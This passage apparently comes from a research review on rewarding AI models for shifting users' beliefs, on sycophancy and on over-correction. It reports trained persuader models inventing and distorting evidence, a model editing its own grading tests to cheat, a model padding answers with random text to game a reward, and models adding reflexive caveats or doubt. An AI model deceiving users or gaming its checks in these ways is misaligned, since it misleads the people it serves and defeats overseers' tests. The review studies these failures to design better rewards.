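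Honest argument could also earn the reward, but the reward gave the model no reason to prefer it. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games to see which of 42 tactics were associated with larger belief shifts, after controlling for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. The tactics most strongly associated with success included distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe, but also logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgments).

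The researchers then tested whether the prosecutor models could recognise claims they had made up. They took fabricated claims about the case from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true. Sometimes they asked outside the game, and sometimes during the trial, while the model was still playing the prosecutor and a judge required a truthful answer.

The models made more mistakes in the middle of the trial. As training went on, they became worse at recognising the same false claims, even though the claims they invented later were easier to recognise. Some of the fabrication may therefore have been error rather than deliberate deception. If a divergence reward had the same effect, a developer could not find groundless objections just by asking the model whether it believed them.

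### Which remedies lasted

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to make the prosecutor persuade honestly. They gave it written definitions of the permitted and forbidden tactics, and they fine-tuned some versions on 614 games without misaligned tactics, written either by the same model or by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They also added the penalty described earlier for misaligned tactics.

| Remedy | When measured | Change in misaligned tactics, smaller model | Change in misaligned tactics, larger model |
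|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | Before reward training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | Before reward training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before reward training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

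The improvements in the first three rows faded once the models began training on belief shift alone, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. In some games, the model identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and used them anyway.

Penalties worked for longer but made the prosecutor less persuasive. With guidance and a penalty, the belief shift grew by 27% and 26% for the two models. It had grown by 76% and 132% without either, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and length of training differed. Some of the lost persuasion came from fabrications, and removing those does not harm jurors. With GPT-5.4-mini's examples as well, the gains were 31% and 49%, so the models could learn to persuade better while using fewer misaligned tactics.

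The same model played the juror, identified the tactics to penalise and counted them in the final results. A prosecutor could therefore have improved its score partly by learning to use tactics that the model missed. To check the count, computer science doctoral students reviewed the model's judgements about tactics in 30 games, including some from penalised prosecutors, and agreed with 95% of them. This is reassuring, but 30 games is a small sample, and people may be more likely to agree with a judgement they are shown than to reach it on their own.

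The researchers also trained the prosecutor to tell real evidence from invented evidence. It became almost perfect at this but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalised prosecutors used far fewer such tactics but didn't get much better at recognising fabrications. A model can apparently learn to spot false claims and still make them, at least while they earn reward.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply for real people

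The largest experiment with human listeners changed people's minds about politics. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

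For some conversations, the researchers added a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest prediction. This method selects replies without training the chat model, like choosing the most surprising of several answers in the previous section, but here the selection was for predicted movement towards an assigned position.

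With two open models from Meta's Llama family, selection added 2.32 points, or about a third, to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, selection added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Those models may write more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variation to select from.

A loss of about two points in accuracy is small compared with the results from the Old Bailey. Part of the reason may be that choosing the best of 12 replies is much milder than updating a model for 100 steps. Selecting among a model's ordinary replies could not give it a new habit of inventing documents. Training data also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points, while persuasiveness hardly changed.

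People who initially disagreed with the assigned position are the most relevant to a divergence reward, because the model was trying to move them away from their own view. Their opinions moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. This shows that a model can get a large reward by arguing against its user, though it doesn't prove that these people were easier to persuade, since they had further to move.

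The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive choices of model, prompt, training and personalization would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In these conversations the models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

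Some of this persuasion lasts. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

### Whether false claims do the persuading

Facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other style the researchers tried, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Models prompted to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

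A model that makes more claims can make more mistakes. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Taking 25 and 10 as the counts, it made about twice as many accurate claims and over four times as many inaccurate ones when told to use information.

To test whether the inaccurate claims helped persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones after controlling for the total number of claims. So the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion.

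This seems to conflict with the Old Bailey results, where fabrication and success went together. But the instruction to fabricate was a weak test, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. The listeners also differed. Human participants had their own knowledge of British politics, while the simulated jurors were told to accept the prosecutor's evidence as true. Chen and colleagues found that language models give more weight to signs of credibility than people do. An invented document may therefore earn more reward in training with a simulated user than with a real one.

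Even if errors don't help a model change people's minds, a divergence reward would not remove them, because it would encourage the model to say whatever changes minds, whether or not it is accurate.

The reward model's choices probably also depended on something besides the number of claims in each reply. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' replies. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 extra points.

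Accurate corrections can also change people's minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about a misconception they held about economic policy. The conversations reduced the misconceptions in every version of the experiment. When participants first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their political party, the correction had a 28% weaker effect.

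That result gives only limited support to the hope that users will learn to ignore a contrarian. Distrust reduced the model's influence, but most of it remained after an explicit warning. Repeatedly receiving bad advice might make people more sceptical than just reading a message does, though the experiment did not test this.

### Moving a listener without convincing them

Belief change can be a poor target even for a developer who only wants to persuade. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to persuade simulated people to accept proposals on topics such as healthcare, money and work. After each of the listener's replies, they asked the listener three yes-or-no questions in a copy of the conversation hidden from the persuader: whether the persuader understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader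 was persuasive, and whether the listener now felt more open to the proposal.

Each answer scored the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If B is the average of the three scores, the reward for turn t was

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the last score and the first, so the persuader could not earn more by moving the listener back and forth. The researchers multiplied this total by a weight and added a second reward that depended on the outcome and was highest if the listener accepted the proposal outright.

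Rewarding the persuader for changes in listeners' attitudes during the conversation, with a weight of 0.5, raised the share of proposals that listeners fully accepted to 52.5%, from 35.8% when it trained on the outcome alone. Doubling the weight to 1 lowered acceptance to 30.0%, even though listeners ended up with equally favourable attitudes. Without the outcome reward, acceptance was 19.2%.

The experiment used only one training run for each weight, so the exact figures could change if it were repeated. Two of the three questions were about the persuader rather than the proposal, so seeming sympathetic could raise the score by itself. The researchers did not check whether the persuader's claims were true. Still, even a team with no interest in accuracy had to combine belief change with something else to get the result it wanted.

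Training on measured changes in real people's opinions has produced weaker results. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. The team first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments. In the last stage, they trained it to prefer whichever of two arguments for the same claim had changed readers' ratings more.

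Training on persuasive arguments increased the model's effect by 0.30 standard deviations, while the last training stage added only a nonsignificant 0.03. However, the researchers chose their training settings based on whether the model's writing was coherent, not persuasive. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text in this experiment, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single GPT-4o message moved opinions by 6.1 points. The experiment may therefore have been poor at detecting persuasion in general.

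Simulated listeners carry the opposite risk of changing their minds too readily, even when they are right. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), whom Wei and colleagues cite, state this problem in their title, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*. If simulated listeners do this, a divergence reward based on them would favor models that talk them out of the truth.

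### Persuasion without lies

A model can also steer people without saying anything false. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to move a simulated listener's stance towards a chosen position. The model became significantly more persuasive, including with listener models not used in training. Their method draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, which assumes that the persuader never lies and that the listener is rational and knows how the persuader selects information. The persuader therefore cannot shift the listener's belief on average, but can still influence their decisions.

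Each of the hundred programmers is 90% sure that a different function is safe, and will add a lock unless they are at least 80% sure. Ten of the functions are unsafe, so if an assistant proves the truth about every function, ten programmers add a lock. An assistant rewarded for the number of locks added could instead pass on complaints about all ten unsafe functions and 39 of the safe ones. The 49 programmers who receive a complaint know this policy, so their confidence drops to 39/49, or just under 80%, and they all add a lock. Every complaint is genuine and the average confidence across all hundred is still 90%, but 39 programmers have done unnecessary work.

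The divergence reward would work better in this case. Its KL form would give an average of 0.33 nats for telling these programmers the whole truth and only 0.08 for the selective complaints. When users are this rational, rewarding movement in any direction encourages the assistant to disclose everything, while rewarding movement towards one decision encourages it to withhold information.

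## What happens when models are trained not to agree

Training against sycophancy can reward disagreement, much as a divergence reward does. If the user is wrong in every training example, a model can score perfectly by rejecting whatever users say. The result is over-correction, in which the model rejects users even when they are right. This is the best-documented form of contrarianism in AI assistants, and researchers have measured it in models they trained.

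### Rejecting valid corrections

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, collected 1,000 cases of a model answering a question wrongly. They then added a message in which the user suggested the right answer but said they were unsure, and counted how often the model accepted the correction.

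The team tested four methods on three small open models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The methods were a prompt telling the model to think step by step, fine-tuning on artificial examples of disagreement with users' false claims, GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, and the team's own method, SMART. The table compares how often the models accepted valid corrections with how often they answered correctly when the user's question contained an error.

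| Method | Right answers when the user states an error | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 4–9% | 61–75% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 20–24% | 27–47% |
| GRPO | 28–37% | 36–50% |
| SMART | 43–50% | 65–80% |

With no remedy, the models correctly answered 7–12% of the questions containing an error, so anti-sycophancy fine-tuning helped a little. But the fine-tuned models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for models with no remedy, so the exact drop in acceptance is unknown. The closest substitute is the step-by-step prompt, which involved no training and left the models about as sycophantic as before. Compared with that prompt, fine-tuning lowered acceptance by 27 to 40 percentage points.

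The user was right in all 1,000 cases, so a model that always gave in would have had a 100% acceptance rate. A high rate is therefore not a good sign on its own. SMART's result is impressive because it did well on both measures.

SMART first has the model explore many lines of reasoning, branching more often where it is unsure how to continue. Each step then earns

reward = entropy before the step − entropy after the step,

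where entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the answer. Entropy also falls when a model becomes surer of a wrong answer, so a complete line of reasoning earns a further reward only if its final answer is correct. The model then learns from these rewards through reinforcement learning.

In SMART's training examples, too, the user was wrong or had no grounds for objecting, yet the trained models still accepted most valid corrections. Training on one-sided examples therefore doesn't always lead to over-correction. Rewarding useful reasoning steps seems to have taught the models to be selective about when to disagree, rather than to distrust users in general, although the experiment covered only small, older models.

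### Groundless pressure and real evidence

A model needs to resist users who merely insist but still listen to those who have evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these abilities separately. They call it "unsupported yielding" when a model gives up a right answer though the user has offered no new information, and "rational updating" when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence.

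In one example, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, but changes its answer to "poet" when the user doubts it. In another, it wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, but corrects itself after reading a note about Max Bruch. A measure that counted only changed answers would score both cases the same.

In the experiment, each model answered a question and then received a second message. The researchers applied pressure by having the user propose a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure. They supplied evidence by sending a reference note that supported the right answer, and also tried presenting the note's contents as the user's opinion.

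Three of the four open models tested gave up between 50% and 74% of their right answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. On average, the four models corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers after reading a reference note, but only 40–56% when the same text appeared to come from the user. So even before any training against sycophancy, the models gave evidence less weight when it appeared to come from the user.

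The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies and makes one reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Some pairs favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, and others favoured correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify.

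| Training examples | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Updating on evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training made the model more resistant to pressure, but it reduced updating by more than it increased resistance. Before training, the model answered about 63% of such questions correctly, gave up 91% of those right answers under pressure, and corrected 80% of its wrong answers after reading a note.

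Suppose the model answers 100 questions, then faces groundless pressure on every right answer and receives a reference note on every wrong one. The untrained model would finish with about 35 right answers, most of them corrections. After training to resist pressure, it would still finish with about 35, but most would be answers it had right at first and kept. After training on both kinds of example, it would finish with about 51. These totals are approximate because the starting rates and the changes come from different questions.

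This was one of the worst cases. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, training the same model to resist pressure lowered yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by about ten points. Across the two Llama models and Google's Gemma, the training reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Some form of updating got worse in nine of them, though a few of the losses were small. In Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, yielding instead rose on all four question sets.

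Training on both kinds of example depends on balanced data, and it still failed to improve both abilities together in seven of 16 combinations. Training only on evidence could cause the opposite fault. On algebra problems, it raised Llama-3.1's updating by 15.0 points but also its yielding by 11.7 points.

The reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model that always followed them would have scored perfectly on updating. Training a model on this measure alone might make it easy to mislead with a false document.

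### Resistance to users and to better sources

Much more capable models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions. Each question included a suggested answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

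Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Opus 5 is much better if judged on sycophancy alone. But it adopted only 27% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

The suggestion was right in half of these cases, where the model had first answered wrongly, and wrong in the other half, where the model had first answered correctly. A model that could always tell good suggestions from bad would therefore have adopted 50% of them. Opus 5 adopted 27% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the right ones. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

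Neither model separated good suggestions from bad very well, but judging Sonnet 5 by these figures is a little unfair. The prompts presented the sources as trustworthy, so the models had good reason to trust them and no way of knowing that the sources would be wrong half the time.

Differences between two models can have many causes, so the researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model by adding instructions that warned only about the user's opinions. The models then adopted fewer suggestions from users, but also fewer from trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). The instructions seem to have made the models less responsive to suggestions in general.

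Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please anyone. The researchers told a model that its answer would be scored on accuracy, and that either the user would see it or only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. This supports the researchers' view that factual sycophancy comes largely from giving unsupported claims too much weight, whoever will read the answer.

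### Why the two abilities change together

Both teams looked for an explanation inside small open models. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two groups shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. The overall changes in the networks' internal activity were also in similar directions for the two behaviours.

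Such overlap could be a side effect of reading any second message. To test this, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that helped produce sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, while scores on reading, factual recall and programming stayed close to their original levels. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from trustworthy sources, even when the corrections were right. The researchers had chosen the weights without using examples from such sources, so this is good evidence that the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights.

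When the researchers chose the 1,000 weights again using only examples of models following trustworthy sources, about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70–85%. Sycophancy and following trustworthy sources therefore share many weights but not all, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other.

Ma and colleagues tried to improve updating without increasing yielding by removing the part shared by the two directions of internal activity before adjusting the models. The number of settings that achieved this rose from five to ten out of 36. This was a small success on only one set of questions.

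These results concern facts. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights controlled flattery or excessive validation of users' personal judgments, so a developer might be able to reduce flattery without making the model unresponsive to evidence.

### Retreating into uncertainty

A model can also stop agreeing without contradicting anyone. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, 2026) asked three commercial models 12,165 questions taken from Chinese web searches. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Some prompts included a user's opinion, and others included both the opinion and an instruction not to go along with it unless it was true.

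The table shows how much this instruction changed the share of right answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Reasoning before answering | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | No | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | Yes | +7.2 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | −3.2 | −6.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | No | −4.3 | −10.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Yes | −4.5 | −3.6 |

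The instruction lowered accuracy in all six settings when the user was right, and raised it for only one of the three models, Qwen-Plus, when the user was wrong. Even for Qwen-Plus with reasoning switched on, the instruction reduces overall accuracy if users are right more than about 52% of the time, so the programmers who are right 90% of the time would get worse answers.

Some loss is expected, because a model that copies its users scores well when they are right. A stricter test compares each model with its own performance when the user gives no opinion. DeepSeek and Doubao without reasoning did worse than this baseline, even though the user was right. DeepSeek answered 44.8% of questions correctly when given the user's correct opinion and the instruction, compared with 51.5% when given neither.

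Much of the accuracy was lost because the models answered "uncertain" more often. When users were right, Doubao without reasoning gave that answer 31.8% of the time before the instruction and 47.3% after it. The instruction also explained when "uncertain" was the proper answer, which may have encouraged the models to use it. The effect on a user could still resemble manufactured doubt. A programmer who correctly believes that a function is safe would hear that its safety is unclear, although no evidence against it had appeared.

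Qwen-Plus with reasoning behaved differently. When users were right, its accuracy fell mainly because it gave more wrong answers, so it was contradicting more of those users outright.

### From ignoring users to opposing them

A stubborn model gives the same answer whatever the user believes. A model trained on a divergence reward might go further and change its answer to oppose the user. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, devised a score for the kind of test described earlier, in which users with opposite beliefs ask the same question:

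S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user favours yes ÷ share when the user favours no),

with a tiny constant added to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. A stubborn model scores zero, a sycophantic one scores above zero, and a contrarian one scores below it. They used it on debates such as whether video games make children smarter.

Five of the six models tested on such debates had positive average scores. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged close to zero (−0.06) but fell to −0.35 when users sounded certain. It then said "yes" less than half as often to users who were sure the answer was yes as to users who were sure it was no.

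Bhalla and Gligorić then tried to reduce sycophancy with a prompt instead of training. They gave each model ten worked examples that considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and if the user had suggested nothing. This brought most models' scores close to zero. But Haiku 4.5, which had little sycophancy to remove, moved further into opposition, with scores of −0.08, −0.24 and −0.37 for users with low, medium and high certainty.

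The score for very certain users had hardly changed, so most of the new opposition was to users who were less sure. A remedy strong enough to correct a sycophantic model had pushed Haiku, which was already resistant, past neutrality. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that Haiku became less accurate, but it does show that the user's opinion was still influencing the answers, by pushing them away from that opinion.

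Telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable. It made a Llama model more sycophantic and made Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to disagree with users. Bhalla and Gligorić also warn that if developers train models to do well on a sycophancy benchmark, the models may learn just to disagree or hedge.

Less agreement does not always lead to over-correction, however. After reading the worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence for or against a claim. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) provides further counter-evidence. It used persona steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity to make it behave more like a certain character. The characters included a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate.

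The researchers measured sycophancy with philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. On the open model Qwen 3 32B, the three critical characters reduced the preference for the user's answer, on average, 98% as much as a pattern designed specifically to reduce sycophancy. On Gemma 2 27B, the figure was 68%. Random patterns also reduced sycophancy on Qwen, so part of the effect there may have come simply from disturbing the model.

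The team then gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. It stated the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered towards the skeptic or the judge, as it did without steering. When it was steered towards the devil's advocate, three cases were unclear. One reply from the skeptic began by respectfully disagreeing that water is a chemical element, then correctly explained that it is a compound.

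These results are encouraging, but the test was small and an AI model graded the replies. Over-correction would show up as rejecting true claims, but the test included only eight, and a model that wrongly rejected 30% of true claims in general would still have about a 6% chance of getting all eight right. Qwen also judged the claims correctly without steering. Beigi and colleagues tested the harder situation, in which the model is wrong and has to learn from the user. Kelkar and colleagues did not test whether steering makes a model worse at accepting corrections, which it may do even if it leaves the model's knowledge intact.

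### Complaints about deployed assistants

People who use commercial assistants have begun to complain about needless disagreement as well as flattery. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (November 2026), Horn wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a caveat or dispute a minor point when a plain yes or no would be correct. Horn's example is a reply in which Claude Opus 5.5 called a claim literally wrong but a weaker version of it plausible. Horn reports seeing such wording constantly, with little connection to whether the claim is true.

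This closely resembles the habit of disputing users when they are right, which a divergence reward would encourage. But it is one person's anecdote, with no count of how often the caveats were justified. Horn suggests several possible causes, including attempts to avoid sycophancy, imitation of how knowledgeable people talk, and training that rewarded caveats for some other reason. Horn also considers the habit less serious than GPT-4o's flattery.

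An informal test in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found that ChatGPT could qualify its answers and still be sycophantic. The journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. When the journalist claimed in a new conversation that social media had made people lonelier, ChatGPT broadly agreed but added a qualification. Both replies sounded independent, but the second was closer to the user's view. That difference may be reasonable if the evidence favours the second claim, but a single pair of questions can't settle whether it does.

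ChatGPT also refused to accept that humans use only 10% of their brains, even when the writer claimed to have researched the subject. In the same article, Reddit users disagree about whether ChatGPT has become less flattering. Reports like these can suggest what to measure, but they can't show whether excessive disagreement is common or what causes it.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written rules give a model no reason to disagree for its own sake. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, the company wanted a model to act more like "a firm sounding board" than a sponge that hands out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. A sounding board gives honest resistance, but the phrase alone doesn't specify how much resistance is too much.

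OpenAI reorganized the document on October 29, 2026, around five values. The most basic is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, respecting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. Under the new version, the model should approach questions objectively unless a user explicitly asks for an answer from a particular point of view. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should not infer such a request merely from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

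*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good reply explains what supporters and critics say, while the bad reply slants the news towards the user's politics. A reply slanted the other way to challenge the user would be no more objective.

Another passage that thezvi quotes warns against seeking immediate approval, but also against deciding privately what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but should leave the decision to them. This allows a model to tell the programmer about a bug report they haven't seen, but it doesn't support vague warnings meant only to make the programmer less sure.

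Under the Spec, models should also be open about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Reflexive caveats would conflict with that aim, because they make a model seem less certain than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new document.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. thezvi describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. This difference could affect how models disagree, because a rule against flattery is easier to turn into a score than a general commitment to good judgment. If the score penalizes flattery but not excessive disagreement, a model can satisfy it by disagreeing too much.

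A developer that writes rules for its models still has to check whether the models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of OpenAI tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. A test for over-correction would need to include users who are right. Anthropic's count of sycophantic conversations, described earlier, measures only excessive agreement, so a model that rejected every correction could score 0% on it.

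## Paying only for true corrections

Rewarding a model for disagreeing or for changing users' minds is flawed because neither reward depends on whether the user was right. The simplest fix is to make the reward also depend on whether the model's correction is true.

### Four cases and three rules

For a yes-or-no claim, the user is either right or wrong, and the model either agrees or disagrees. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) labels the four combinations genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement, correct disagreement and incorrect disagreement, which is where contrarianism shows up.

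A developer could bring truth into the reward in three ways:

- Correctness alone: pay 1 for a true reply and 0 for a false one, whatever happens to the user's belief.
- Truth gate: pay for the belief shift, but only if the reply is true.
- Truth bonus: pay for the belief shift in every case, and add 1 if the reply is true.

Suppose the programmer is 90% sure that a function is safe. Agreement raises this to 97%, and a convincing objection lowers it to 10%. The table shows the rewards, with the belief shift measured by KL divergence.

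| Case | Correctness alone | Truth gate | Truth bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right, model agrees (genuine agreement) | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| User right, model disagrees (incorrect disagreement) | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| User wrong, model agrees (sycophantic agreement) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| User wrong, model disagrees (correct disagreement) | 1 | 1.76 | 2.76 |

Rewarding only correctness always scores the true reply higher, but a model could get the maximum score by telling people things they already know. The truth bonus rewards new information but fails when the user is right, because talking the programmer out of a true belief scores 1.76 and agreeing scores only 1.04.

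A bonus above 1.72 would fix this for the programmer, but not for more confident users. Moving a user from 99% confidence to 1% earns 4.50 nats, and moving one from 99.9% to 0.1% earns 6.89. KL divergence has no upper limit as the prior approaches certainty, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every user.

The absolute shift cannot exceed 1, so a bonus above 1 would always put true replies ahead of false ones. The developer would still have to get the size right, and *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that additive bonuses are extremely sensitive to scale. A truth gate avoids this problem because a false reply earns nothing, however far it moves the user.

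### Gates in training

The closest experiments limit rewards for variety to correct answers, where variety means difference from the model's other answers rather than from a user's beliefs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, trained models on maths problems and gave an extra reward for solutions unlike the model's other attempts at the same problem. When every attempt could earn this reward, accuracy on new problems fell sharply and the answers became extremely long. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the extra reward only to correct solutions avoided both problems.

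Hu and colleagues calculated the reward from differences in a potential, a method that stops agents from collecting reward by going in circles. But their differences add up to the variety of the finished answer, not to zero, so without a gate an unusual wrong answer still gets a higher reward than an ordinary wrong one.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared adding two rewards with multiplying them. In one task, a model combined numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the file of tests that graded it, so it could cheat by editing the tests. One reward was for passing the tests. The other came from a second model that had learned to distinguish the first model's answers from a set of example answers. This reward was higher when an answer resembled the examples.

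When the researchers added the two rewards, a cheating answer still got some reward for passing, but when they multiplied them, it got almost none once the second model had learned to recognise the cheat. With multiplied rewards, the model cheated about 1% of the time, compared with more than 96% for models rewarded only for passing. On a bug-fixing task, adding and multiplying worked about equally well because the two rewards mostly favoured the same answers. A gate therefore matters most when a model can raise one reward by lowering the other, as an assistant can when it says something false to change someone's mind.

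Developers can also build truth gates for ordinary prose. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward in which a language model compares a whole reply with documents from a search and scores it 1 if it finds no conflict and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the belief shift by this score would give a truth gate.

### What the gate still favours

Suppose a hundred programmers are each 90% sure that a different function is safe, ten of them are wrong, and the model has the correct answer for every function. If it always gives that answer, the gated reward totals 20.9 nats, of which 17.6 come from correcting the ten who are wrong. The reward for each correction is more than forty times the reward for a confirmation. Part of this difference is reasonable, since people who are wrong have more to learn, but it also creates an incentive to look for mistakes that don't matter.

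The effect depends on the training method. Standard GRPO divides differences in reward between replies to the same prompt by the spread of those rewards. If half the replies are true and receive 0.04 while the false ones receive nothing, training reinforces the true ones as strongly as if they had received 1.76. This removes the difference in reinforcement between conversations with users who are right and those with users who are wrong.

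It does not remove differences in reward between replies within a conversation. Suppose the programmer is right that the function is safe, but names the wrong version of the library as the first safe one. One reply confirms the main point and earns 0.04. Another corrects the version number, which the programmer was also 90% sure of, and earns 1.76. Both replies are true, but training reinforces the correction.

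*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) gives an example of this kind of pedantry in a model that had no such reward. Asked whether striking a match had caused it to light, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered no, because oxygen, the chemistry of the match head and the absence of wind were also necessary. Those conditions are real, but by ordinary standards the answer is wrong. A gate that checked only the supporting facts would accept that answer.

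A gate that checks only the final answer is also easy to exploit. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for correct answers and variety learned to solve a maths problem and then add random text. When the variety reward was reduced for text unrelated to the question, the model switched to random text that was superficially on topic. The problem did not occur when a reward model graded the whole response. An assistant could similarly confirm that a function is safe and then mention the day of its first release, so a grader would need to judge whether the whole reply is relevant as well as true.

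### Gambling on a correction

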